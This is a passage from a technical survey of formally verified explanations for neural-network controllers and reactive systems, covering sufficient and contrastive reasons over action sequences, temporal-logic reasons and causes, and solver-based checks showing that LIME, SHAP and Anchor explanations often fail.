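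There are two possible causes: the program may have kept an input whenever a query ran out of time, or the code may use fewer transition constraints than the paper lists. Either would make the reasons too long but not false, so the shares of solved cases are probably more informative than the sizes. Bassan and colleagues have published the code and the trained agents, so other researchers can check both possibilities.

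The sizes also help with a question from the previous section about the eight-step GridWorld run whose minimum reason has five inputs. One of these inputs is a sensor reading from the sixth step, and the other four come from the first. No method found a reason with fewer than five inputs for any GridWorld execution, including the first step of each run on its own, so four inputs from the first step are probably not enough to force the first move. If so, the sixth-step reading helps establish a move the robot had already made, much as the second lidar reading does in (∅, {x1}).

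Bassan and colleagues also used the contrastive sets from the backward method to test LIME and SHAP explanations on the same benchmarks, and few of the explanations passed.

### Explaining a plan from its starting state

Selvey and colleagues have an easier search problem, because their reasons contain only facts about the starting state. By the theorem in the previous section, it is enough to carry the known facts forward and check that the partial state at each step, z1, …, zn, explains its own action. Their algorithm makes these checks one at a time:

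```
1  z1 ← all facts about the starting state
2  carry z1 forward through the actions to get z2, …, zn
3  for each fact x in z1:
4      for each step i = 1, …, n:
5          remove x from zi
6          if zi no longer forces action i:
7              put x back at every step and go to the next fact
8          if action i gives x's variable a new value:
9              go to the next fact, leaving x out
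10 return z1
```

Lines 8 and 9 save queries. In the holiday example, withdrawing money gives Yvette cash whether or not she had any before. If the explanation could omit "no cash" up to that point, later steps would not need checking, because their partial states are the same with or without it.

With m state variables, the algorithm makes at most n·m solver queries, each containing one copy of the network. The forward method for GridWorld and TurtleBot has the same bound, but its queries also contain the transitions. Selvey and colleagues' queries don't need the transitions because a simple update has already computed what is known at step i.

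The result is always minimal under their definition. If some zi fails to force its action, the theorem guarantees that a real starting state leads to a different sequence, so the counterexample can't be spurious like the one in the lidar example. This depends on their assumptions about the planning problem. Selvey and colleagues point out that the algorithm might not return a minimal explanation when there is background knowledge about which states are possible. Their slower method, which puts all n copies of the network into one query, still would.

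#### Turning the policies into constraints

The experiments use policies called Action Schema Networks, or ASNets. These networks alternate between layers with a small module for each possible action and layers with a module for each proposition, such as "block 2 is on block 1". Modules of the same type share their weights, so a policy trained on small problems can also run on larger ones from the same domain.

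Selvey and colleagues translated the networks into constraints for Gurobi, a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Two features of ASNets made this harder than it would be for a ReLU network. The activation function contains an exponential, which Gurobi approximates with straight segments, so an UNSAT answer is a proof only up to numerical error. The networks also often give several actions the same score, and the policy breaks these ties by a fixed order. Without constraints that encode this order, the solver could return a tied action as a counterexample. These constraints slow the solver down a lot, so the program adds them only after a tie occurs.

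#### Results in four planning domains

Selvey and colleagues explained plans in four standard domains. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks. In Gripper, a robot carries balls between two rooms. In n-Puzzle, the policy solves a sliding-tile puzzle, here on a 2 × 2 grid. In Parking, it moves cars between kerbs. The time limit was three hours per explanation, or four for Gripper.

| Domain | Problems | Policy reached the goal | Explained, of those | Actions in the plan | Solver calls |
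|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–10 blocks | 90 | 71% | 100% | 2–26 | 17–2,176 |
| Gripper, 1–15 balls | 15 | 100% | 93% | 3–41 | 16–1,442 |
| n-Puzzle | 11 | 100% | 100% | 1–6 | not reported |
| Parking, 2 cars | 22 | 55% | 100% | 1–6 | not reported |

The researchers left eight Blocksworld problems and two Parking problems out of the detailed results because of large numerical errors in the solver. They also computed explanations only when the policy reached the goal within 150 steps. Their definition also covers failed plans, which would often interest an engineer more, but the experiments don't show how long explanations of failed plans are or how hard they are to compute.

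The version with all n copies in one query was 5 to 10 times slower. It could explain the short plans in n-Puzzle and Parking, but not Gripper plans with more than four balls or the largest Blocksworld problems. The step-by-step algorithm explained a Gripper plan of 41 actions, nearly three times as long as the longest GridWorld run. The Gripper and GridWorld results are not directly comparable, because a planning problem with deterministic actions leaves nothing unknown after the starting state.

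Most Gripper explanations contain a quarter of the propositions in the input. They give the actual positions of the robot and the balls, which implies that the propositions placing them anywhere else are false. The n-Puzzle explanations are small partly because many input propositions only describe which squares are next to each other, and these never change.

The solver took almost all the running time, and its queries generally became harder as the algorithm removed more facts. With fewer facts fixed, more states are possible, so it is harder to prove that none of them leads to a different action. Counterexamples become easier to find, but when the solver finds one, the algorithm puts the fact back and returns to the harder kind of query.

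The number of calls did not predict the total time well. Blocksworld needed more calls than Gripper, but each call was relatively easy. Gripper became slow sooner as the networks grew, largely because of ties between equally good balls. For problems with one to nine balls, the solver needed the tie-breaking constraints only when the number of balls was odd, so the running time rose and fell as the researchers added balls.

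Ordinary ASNets for larger n-Puzzle and Parking problems were too big for the solver, even though these domains are small. Selvey and colleagues therefore used a training method that removes most of the network's modules, but they could not train these smaller networks to solve the larger problems.

They also tested how much the order of deletion matters. They scored each variable's sensitivity by how close a change in its value came to altering the policy's choice, then ran the algorithm in both increasing and decreasing order of sensitivity. The order had only a moderate effect on explanation size and running time, except in Parking. This is some evidence that a poor importance score would do limited damage if an engineer used it only to decide which facts to test first.

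### Work since 2023

Little of the later work computes provable reasons for sequences of a neural network's actions. Some of it makes single decisions easier to explain. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for instance, merges neurons that behave alike to produce a smaller network whose range of outputs encloses the original's. A proof about the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. The forward method could probably use the same technique, since each of its queries contains only one copy of the network.

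*STACHE* (2025) also explains single actions of a reinforcement-learning agent. It gives the set of nearby states in which the agent would act the same way and the smallest changes to the state that would make it act differently.

In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) look several steps ahead by sampling actions from the policy, running them in a simulator and building a tree of possible futures. They prove that, with enough samples, the tree identifies the policy's most probable action, provided there is only one. The tree shows an engineer where an action may lead, but it doesn't identify a set of inputs that forces the action.

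Frenkel and Rutman Moshe compute sufficient reasons over many steps, but for finite-state systems rather than neural networks. Their reasons explain why an infinite run has a property, such as never granting a user access, rather than why a controller chose a list of actions.

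## Explaining behaviour that has no last step

An engineer studying a controller may ask why a vehicle never moves again, or why a server never responds to one of its users. These questions don't concern any particular action, and a k-step execution can't settle them, because the missing event could still happen at step k + 1. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore explain why an infinite run of a system has a given property.

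Cutting runs off at a fixed length can produce odd reasons. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, explain properties of finite runs. In one example, a delivery agent must charge at the step after its battery runs low. If the battery runs low at the last step, that alone is a sufficient reason for a violation, because there is no next step at which to charge.

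### Temporal logic and a biased arbiter

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for properties of runs. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- ○p: p holds at the next step.
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later step.
- □p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step until then.

The operators combine. For example, □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, because at every step there is still a p to come.

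Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's main example is an arbiter, a program that controls two users' access to a shared resource. At each step, the inputs r1 and r2 show which users are requesting access, and the outputs g1 and g2 show which users get it. This arbiter is biased because it grants every request from user 1 but grants user 2's requests only if user 1 has never made one. In the recorded run, both users request access at every step. The property to explain is □¬g2, which means that user 2 never gets access.

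The arbiter is a finite-state machine that accepts any inputs at any step. Its current state and inputs determine its outputs and its next state, so the sequence of inputs determines the whole run.

### Reasons made of timed inputs

In Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's definition, a reason is a set R of pairs (t, a), each of which fixes input a at step t to its value in the recorded run π. The set may be infinite, and steps count from 0. R is a sufficient reason for a property φ if

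∀τ: [ τ agrees with π on every (t, a) in R ] → τ satisfies φ,

where τ ranges over all runs of the system. For the arbiter, {(0, r1)} is a sufficient reason for □¬g2, because user 1's request at step 0 shuts user 2 out for good. It is also the only minimal one. Without that request, user 2's own request at step 0 could succeed, so every reason has to contain (0, r1).

A minimal set does not always exist. Suppose user 1 requests access at every step, and we want to explain why user 1 gets it infinitely often (□◇g1). A set is a reason for this exactly when it fixes infinitely many of user 1's requests. If it fixed only finitely many, user 1 could stop requesting access after the last one, and the grants would stop too. But removing one request from an infinite set leaves an infinite set, so every reason contains a smaller reason. The deletion algorithm would remove every request in turn, even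 though a reason must keep infinitely many of them.

### The weakest reason

To deal with such cases, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also allow a reason to be a property of the inputs. A temporal sufficient reason is a set P of input sequences that contains the recorded sequence and for which every run with inputs in P satisfies φ. The minimal temporal reason is the largest such set, and so the weakest property. This matches minimality for sets of timed inputs, where fixing fewer inputs also covers more runs.

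In the recorded run of the arbiter, either "user 1 always requests access" (□r1) or "user 1 requests access at the first step" (r1) is enough to explain why user 1 eventually gets access (◇g1). The weakest reason is "user 1 requests access at some point" (◇r1). The weakest reason why user 1 gets access infinitely often (□◇g1) is "user 1 requests access infinitely often" (□◇r1), although no minimal set of timed inputs exists in this case.

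A unique weakest reason always exists, and the proof is short. Let S contain every input sequence whose run satisfies φ.

1. S is a reason. It contains the recorded inputs, and all its runs satisfy φ by construction.
2. Any other reason P lies inside S, because every run with inputs in P satisfies φ.

To compute S, a program builds an automaton for φ, a finite machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying φ. It combines this automaton with the system and drops the outputs. The size of the resulting automaton grows exponentially with the length of φ but only linearly with the size of the system. LTL can't always express S. In one example, the weakest reason is that an input holds at every even-numbered step, which a small automaton can check but no LTL formula can express.

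The price is that S doesn't depend on the recorded run. It is the property φ translated from outputs into inputs. For □¬g2, assuming that the arbiter grants access only on request, the weakest reason is

(¬r2 U r1) ∨ □¬r2.

In words, user 1 makes a request no later than user 2's first one, or user 2 never makes any. The second possibility does not apply to a run where user 2 makes a request at every step. A user who never asked for access and a user the arbiter shut out would get the same explanation.

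### What checking and finding reasons costs

Checking whether a set of timed inputs or a temporal property is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time. Model checking, which determines whether every run of a system satisfies an LTL formula, has the same complexity. It is a special case of checking a reason, because the empty set is a reason exactly when every run satisfies φ. For finite runs of fixed length, Fionda and colleagues prove that checking a reason is only coNP-complete.

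Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's upper bound for finding a minimal set of timed inputs is triply exponential in the length n of the formula. The function 2^(2^(2^n)) already exceeds 10^77 when n is 3. They do not prove that the problem is this hard, and some cases are much easier. To explain ◇g1, for example, a program can start with the inputs up to the first grant, which are already a finite reason, and delete them one at a time. Each deletion requires one PSPACE check.

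They also call checking minimality PSPACE-complete in their introduction, but they prove only that it is PSPACE-hard, with a doubly exponential upper bound. For a finite set, monotonicity closes the gap because one extra check per input is enough to establish minimality, as for a single decision.

Their prototype found minimal sets for 11 small test cases in 1 to 7 seconds each on a laptop. The finite sets ranged from the empty set to five timed inputs, and two infinite sets fixed one input at every even-numbered step. Computing the weakest temporal reason took about 12 milliseconds, and the resulting automata had one to four states. The systems, runs and properties were hard-coded, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the prototype would run on larger systems.

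In one reported test, the prototype did not return the weakest reason. Every run in that test satisfies the property, so the weakest reason is "true", but the prototype returned □¬a, "input a never occurs". The proof assumes that the system accepts every input at every step, and this test system probably has no runs in which a occurs.

Fionda and colleagues tested their method on six real-world event logs, including one of sepsis cases. They tried to list every minimal reason and every minimal contrastive set for 3,422 instances, but ran out of time on 2,369 of them. In the instances they completed, the median reason contained four to six events, depending on the log, but the median number of reasons per instance ranged from 12 to 177. So with temporal properties, too, one decision can have many correct reasons.

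### Does the duality fail?

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the hitting-set duality for machine-learning models with finitely many features. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe state that this duality fails for reactive systems. They define a contrastive explanation as a whole run that lacks the property, and call it minimal if no other such run changes only some of the inputs it changes. They prove that every minimal contrastive run changes at least one input from every minimal reason. But they say that neither kind of explanation can be derived from the other, because the outcome depends on the system as well as on the property.

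This argument is unconvincing. In their model the inputs determine the run, so whether φ holds is a function of the inputs alone. The system is part of that function, much as a network's weights are part of a classifier. They also point out that avoiding the property requires changing one event from each minimal reason, but this follows from the duality.

Defining contrasts as runs also makes little difference. When each input is either on or off, the set of changed inputs determines the run, and Frenkel and Rutman Moshe describe how to convert one into the other. Fionda and colleagues prove that the duality holds for finite runs.

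The real obstacle is that runs are infinite. Part of the earlier proof still works: a set is a reason exactly when it contains a changed input from every run that lacks the property. The next step uses only minimal contrastive sets, which relies on every contrastive set containing a minimal one. This can fail for infinite sets. To prevent □◇g1, user 1 has to stop making requests at some step, but could always stop one step later and change fewer inputs. So there is no minimal contrastive set, just as there is no minimal reason.

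The duality can fail even when a minimal reason exists. In a run where user 1 always requests access, the only minimal reason for the property "user 1 gets access at the first step or infinitely often" is {(0, r1)}. By the duality, {(0, r1)} would also be a contrastive set. But if user 1 skips only the first request, user 1 still gets access infinitely often, so the property still holds.

However, the duality still holds for many useful properties, including □¬g2, the property in the question about user 2. A single grant to user 2 refutes □¬g2. After that grant, all inputs can return to their recorded values, so every contrastive set contains a finite one, and therefore a minimal one. Every reason also contains a minimal one. We can go through its inputs in order and delete those that are not needed, and the result still hits each finite contrastive set because only finitely many deletions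 affect that set. The same argument works, with the roles of reasons and contrastive sets reversed, for properties such as ◇g1, which a finite part of the run can establish.

### Reasons and causes

A sufficient reason need not be the actual cause of the outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Each throw would have been enough on its own, so "Suzy threw" and "Billy threw" are both minimal sufficient reasons. Most people would say that only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break.

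Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causes captures this judgement. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, restate Halpern's version of the definition. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts can prevent the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
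3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but in fact his rock didn't hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits. This analysis needs variables for which rock hits the bottle as well as for who throws.

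If the definition did not allow variables to be held fixed, the cause would be both throws together, which is also the minimal contrastive set. Fionda and colleagues prove that, for finite runs, minimal contrastive sets are the same as causes under a definition of this kind. For the braking vehicle in (1,1,1), holding variables fixed makes no difference because neither sensor acts before the other, so the actual cause is the two sensor readings together.

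In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues extended the definition of actual causes to infinite runs. In one example, a user of an unbiased arbiter makes two requests in a row and gets one grant. Without the first request, the second would have led to a grant one step later, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not. Under their definition, the arbiter can be reset to the state it was actually in at that point. This removes the later grant, so the first request is identified as the cause.

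*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses a definition without such resets, in which a cause is a set of input sequences. A sequence belongs to the cause if φ holds in its run and in every run that changes only some of the recorded inputs that the sequence changes. When the inputs determine the run, the inputs that the sequence shares with the recorded run form a sufficient reason. The cause therefore joins all the sufficient sets of timed inputs with "or", like the complete reason for a single decision. It is unique, but unlike the weakest temporal reason, it depends on the recorded run.

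The table applies the three definitions to the arbiter. In all three rows, both users request access at every step.

| Property | Minimal sets of timed inputs | Weakest temporal reason | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬g2 | r1 at step 0 | (¬r2 U r1) ∨ □¬r2 | r1 at step 0 |
| ◇g1 | r1 at any one step | ◇r1 | ◇r1 |
| □◇g1 | none | □◇r1 | □◇r1 |

For the question about user 2, the cause leaves out the irrelevant possibility that user 2 never makes a request. But it can be much harder to compute. Carelli and colleagues prove that an automaton for the cause can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the property and exponentially with that of the system.

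Whether a cause has to come before its effect depends on the property being explained. If the formula for the effect uses only ○ to refer to later steps, the cause never needs to mention inputs from after the events it explains. For properties such as □◇g1, the cause and the effect both extend over the whole run, so neither comes before the other.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe compared their prototype with CATS. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe CATS in *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences* as the first tool for automatically checking temporal causes. The two tools disagree most tellingly on an arbiter that grants each user access in turn, whether or not anyone requests it. The prototype accepts ◇r1 as a sufficient reason for ◇g1, while CATS rejects it as a cause. Both answers are correct because user 1 gets access in every run, so any property of the recorded inputs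 is sufficient, even if it makes no difference to the outcome. The weakest reason, "true", does show that the requests are irrelevant, so an engineer should do more than check that a proposed reason is sufficient.

### Why a shield cannot be built

A safety shield is a separate component that corrects a controller's action when it would break a safety rule. Engineers can generate a shield automatically from a formal specification, but sometimes no shield can satisfy the specification because the environment can force a violation. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for short explanations of why this happens.

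In their first example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system responds with an integer y. There are two rules:

- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x at the same step.

The environment can choose x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible for an integer. The explanation is these two values of x. Like a sufficient reason, it is a set of timed inputs that forces an outcome, but this outcome occurs no matter what the controller does.

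The program looks for such an explanation by copying the rules once per step and using a solver to search for environment moves that lead to a violation however the system responds. If the solver finds none, the program tries more steps. Some specifications have no such fixed sequence of moves, or only a long one, so the method can also let the environment's moves depend on the system's earlier moves. For example, one specification has a four-step explanation with fixed moves, but a two-step explanation if the second move can depend on the system's first response.

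The search takes far longer when the moves can depend on earlier responses than when they are fixed. On 16 benchmark specifications, the faster of the two methods searched up to 10 steps in at most 0.03 seconds with fixed moves, after 3 to 7 seconds of preparation. With moves that could react, the same number of steps took 341 to 5,343 seconds.

In a case study with a drone, one explanation shows wind so strong that it pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the controller does. In another, the wind reverses direction from one step to the next, which reveals that the specification allows unrealistic weather. An engineer could correct this fault by limiting how quickly the wind can change. Neither explanation shows why a particular neural network acts as it does, because the method never examines the network.

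### From finite machines to neural controllers

The methods for explaining infinite runs of a system require a finite-state machine, so an engineer must first convert the neural controller and its environment into one. The braking vehicle is small enough to convert by hand. Its lidar reading cannot take an arbitrary value after BRAKE, so we give the machine a memory. The machine receives a new lidar value at every step, but keeps the old one if the vehicle has just braked.

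Suppose a run starts in state (1,1,1), then goes to (1,0,1) and stays there, so the vehicle never moves again (□BRAKE). The only minimal set of timed inputs is the lidar reading at step 0. The weakest temporal reason is "the lidar detects an obstacle at step 0, or the camera detects one at every step". The camera stops detecting the obstacle after step 0, so the second condition does not hold in this run, and the cause is the lidar reading at step 0 alone.

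TurtleBot's inputs are real numbers, so an engineer would first have to divide them into ranges. Each combination of ranges becomes one abstract state, and verification queries can determine which actions the network may choose there. Ten ranges for each of the nine inputs would give a billion combinations. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) lists other ways to obtain finite models, such as extracting Markov chains from trained policies or automata from recurrent networks. Like a transition relation, the extracted model must include everything that can happen.

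*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes finite models in which a state can have several possible successors. Such models violate the assumption that inputs determine the run. Even fixing every input may then fail to guarantee the property φ, and if it does fail, no sufficient reason exists. The published method for computing the weakest reason keeps an input sequence if some run with those inputs satisfies φ. When the same inputs allow several runs, the method must instead keep a sequence only if all of those runs satisfy φ.

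If a finite model allows runs that can't happen in the real system, the reasons derived from it may be longer than necessary, and its contrastive runs may be spurious. The advantage of such a model is that these reasons refer to ranges of values instead of exact readings.

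## How far each kind of explanation is true of the controller

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the controller it describes. An unfaithful explanation may make a false claim, such as that a low battery forced the vehicle to brake when it didn't. It may be true only of a simpler model fitted to the controller. Or it may hold for every input in the engineer's model of the world but fail on one that occurs in operation. A proof rules out false claims about the network over the modelled inputs, but it can't show that the engineer's model is accurate. Saliency scores come without proof, so researchers have used solvers to find out how often the highest-scoring features force a decision.

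### LIME and SHAP against contrastive sets

Bassan and colleagues ran this test on their GridWorld and TurtleBot controllers. For each execution, they used their backward method to find the contrastive sets and a minimum reason. LIME and SHAP then selected the same number of features as the minimum reason. A selection passed if it shared a feature with every contrastive set, which by the hitting-set duality makes it a sufficient reason. The table gives the percentage of selections that passed, by number of steps in the execution.

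| Benchmark | Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | LIME | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GridWorld | SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | LIME | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | SHAP | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the selection to the size of the minimum reason makes this a very strict test, because the selection can't include even one superfluous feature. For the braking vehicle in (1,1,1) and then (1,0,1), the Shapley values from an all-zero baseline are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) at the first step and (1, 0, 0.1) at the second. The minimum reason contains only the first-step lidar reading, but the second-step lidar reading has the highest score and is not a reason by itself. The selection therefore fails, although every score is correct. A two-feature selection would pass, whichever of the two tied first-step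 sensors it added.

The number of possible selections also grows quickly with the length of the run. An eight-step GridWorld run has 64 inputs, and there are 7.6 million ways to choose five of them. A pass rate near zero on long runs is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

Single decisions are a better test. The minimum reasons for one-step GridWorld executions contain at least five of the eight inputs, and there are 56 ways to choose five from eight. Random guessing would pass at least 1.8% of the time, so SHAP's 2% pass rate is no better than guessing. LIME's 15% may be better, depending on how many of the reasons contain more than five inputs, since those are easier to guess. On TurtleBot, both methods probably beat chance.

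The results for longer runs have other weaknesses. Bassan and colleagues don't explain how they combined scores from different steps, and neither LIME nor SHAP uses the transition relation. The backward method can also miss a contrastive set or list a false one, so a bad selection could pass or a good one could fail. None of this affects the single-step results, which show that an engineer who assumes the few top-scoring inputs forced an action will usually be wrong.

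### Earlier checks on classifiers

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already made a similar check in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), using boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They compared LIME with Anchor, a program that searches for anchors. They gave LIME the size of a minimal reason, which need not be the smallest possible, and let Anchor choose its own size. Then they used one query per explanation to check whether the selected features forced the decision. The table shows how often the features did not force it, and how Anchor's selections compared in length with minimal reasons.

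| Dataset | LIME: not sufficient | Anchor: not sufficient | Anchor: average features | Minimal reason: average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor did well only on the lending data, where it selected about as many features as the minimal reasons contained. On the German credit data, it usually selected about two features when nine were needed.

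*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that this is a fair test of Anchor, since Anchor's own definition requires that changes to the remaining features "do not matter". LIME and SHAP have no such requirement, so the researchers had to reinterpret them as methods for selecting features. But Anchor uses samples to estimate whether an anchor meets the requirement, whereas a solver rejects any anchor that fails on a single input, however rare.

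Some of the failures involve ordinary inputs. In a small example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

Other failures depend on inputs that nobody will ever see. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the check on 62 versions of 24 datasets, with and without rules that exclude impossible inputs. For LIME and SHAP, they selected every feature whose score favoured the decision, with no limit on size. On binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values, the share of correct explanations changed as follows:

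| Method | Any input allowed | Impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% |

SHAP's 95% pass rate is far above its 2% on GridWorld. The networks and data differ, and so does the rule for turning scores into a selection of features. Selecting every feature with a favourable score makes it much easier to include a sufficient reason, and most of the correct selections contained superfluous features. A pass rate therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the scores.

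### Exact Shapley values and irrelevant features

Tools such as SHAP usually estimate Shapley values, but Huang and Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that exact values can mislead too. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, in the same decision, a feature that belongs to no minimal reason can get a non-zero score while a feature in a minimal reason gets a score of 0.

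An example, not from their papers, shows how. A warehouse vehicle has two inputs, docking mode and an obstacle sensor. In docking mode it moves at 1 m/s whatever the sensor reads, because the sensor detects the dock as an obstacle. Otherwise it stops if the sensor detects something and drives at 4 m/s if not. When the vehicle is docking and the sensor reads 1 (obstacle detected), its speed is 1 m/s. Docking mode is the only minimal reason for that speed.

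Now let v(C) be the average speed when we know only the inputs in C and the others are equally likely to be 0 or 1:

- With neither input known, the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5.
- With only docking mode known, it is 1.
- With only the sensor reading known, it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.
- With both known, it is 1.

Revealing docking mode first changes the average by −0.5, and revealing it second changes it by +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. The sensor's changes are −1 and 0, so its value is −0.5. The sensor therefore gets all the credit, although it has no effect in docking mode. If the top speed were 2 m/s instead of 4, the values would be 0.25 for docking mode and −0.25 for the sensor, although the vehicle would behave the same way in docking mode.

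Scoring the action instead (1 if the speed is 1 m/s, otherwise 0) corrects this example, giving 0.5 for docking mode and 0 for the sensor. But it doesn't always help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant feature of the four has the largest absolute score.

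A Shapley value of zero does not mean that an input played no part, though it is commonly read that way. These scores can still reasonably be defended as correct answers to a different question, namely how learning an input's value changes our estimate of the speed. If we don't yet know that the vehicle is docking, learning that the sensor reads 1 does lower that estimate. This defence agrees with Beechey and colleagues' view that a Shapley value has a meaning only once we specify what it explains.

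Another objection is that the result depends on defining relevance by minimal reasons, when only the shortest, or minimum, reasons might matter. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out that every minimum reason is also minimal, so a feature that occurs in no minimal reason occurs in no minimum one. It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to later research to determine which functions have the problem.

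Later papers in the same line of work try to repair Shapley values instead of rejecting them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the function v, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacing it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) says that with a better v, a feature's score should be 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and the method should work for outputs that aren't numbers, such as left, right and forward.

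One way to meet both requirements is to set v(C) to 1 if C is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature then never lowers v. Adding it raises v for some set exactly when the feature belongs to a minimal reason, so irrelevant features get 0 and relevant ones get a positive score. For the braking vehicle in (1,1,1), the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The controller that needs both sensors gets the same scores, so the ambiguity described earlier remains.

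### Inputs that never occur together

A reason may be longer than necessary if it has to cover combinations of values that never occur, as Gorji and Rubin's example of the two drugs showed.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by learning rules from the training data, such as "if the person is a husband, then he is married". Their solver ignores any input that breaks a rule. On the income data, the smallest reasons for a binarised network's decisions shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3. For boosted trees on the lending data, which already had short reasons, the average fell only from 1.99 to 1.80. Contrastive sets get larger instead, because changing only one feature often breaks a rule. In some cases, the smallest set grew from 2 features to 13.

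The extra computation is modest. Learning the rules took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets and up to 3,000 seconds for the others. Finding a reason for a binarised network took 152 milliseconds on average with the rules and 196 without them.

The larger drawback is that the guarantee no longer covers inputs that break a rule. On average, a rule held for about 99% of test examples, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules failed on 1% of inputs, the average input would break 20 of them. Any one reason depends on far fewer rules, and Yu and colleagues' program lists them so that a person can check whether they are sensible.

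For a controller, the excluded inputs may be the ones that matter most. Suppose a vehicle brakes only when both its lidar and its camera detect an obstacle, and the two sensors agree in all the recorded data. With the learned rule "lidar and camera agree", the explanation for braking needs only the lidar reading. But if the camera fails and reads 0, the vehicle drives on even though the lidar still detects the obstacle. The rule is correct for normal operation, but it excludes the sensor failure that an engineer would most want an explanation to cover.

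In GridWorld, Bassan and colleagues restrict each coordinate to ten values and each obstacle sensor to three, but a query about one step lets position and obstacle readings vary independently. On any given map, the position determines the readings. Adding the map as a constraint could shorten the explanations, but they would then hold only on that map.

The other remedy is to check only a region around the recorded input. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also considers only one dangerous alternative, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. Its method, ViTaX, ranks the features by how strongly they affect that mistake. It then uses a solver to find the longest run of features, from the start of the ranking, that can change by up to ε without the wrong sign's score overtaking the right one's. A binary search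 keeps the number of solver queries low.

The guarantee covers only the two classes that the solver compares, so the network could still mistake the stop sign for a "no passing" sign. Likewise, a proof for TurtleBot that "forward" can't score higher than "left" would not rule out a right turn.

### When the transition rules are wrong

Reasons for sequences also depend on the transition relation. The braking vehicle's reason ({x1}, ∅) holds only if the lidar reading stays at 1 while the vehicle stands still. If the obstacle is a pedestrian who walks away, the reading drops to 0, and the vehicle goes if the camera also detects nothing. The reason is then false for the real vehicle, even though the proof is correct for the model.

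Bassan and colleagues wrote TurtleBot's transition rules by hand, and the rules describe an ideal robot that turns without error in a room where nothing else moves. The equations no longer hold if a wheel slips slightly or a person crosses the room. The rules also limit lidar readings during a turn to between 0.2 and 1, so the proofs don't cover turns in which an obstacle gives a reading below 0.2.

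The published rule for the angle to the target does not account for the angle wrapping around. A 30-degree turn changes this input by 1/12 of its range, so the range from 0 to 1 covers a full circle, and somewhere on that circle a real right turn must take the input from near 0 to near 1. The rule only subtracts 1/12 for a right turn, which would give a negative number there, outside the permitted range. Unless the code treats this case separately, the model has no next state for such a turn, and a reason could pass every query but still fail on a robot that turns past this point.

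Engineers can look for such errors by recording a real robot and checking whether the transition relation permits every step in the log. A single forbidden step refutes the model. A log without violations is only evidence that the model is right, so even a correct proof about the network depends partly on ordinary testing.

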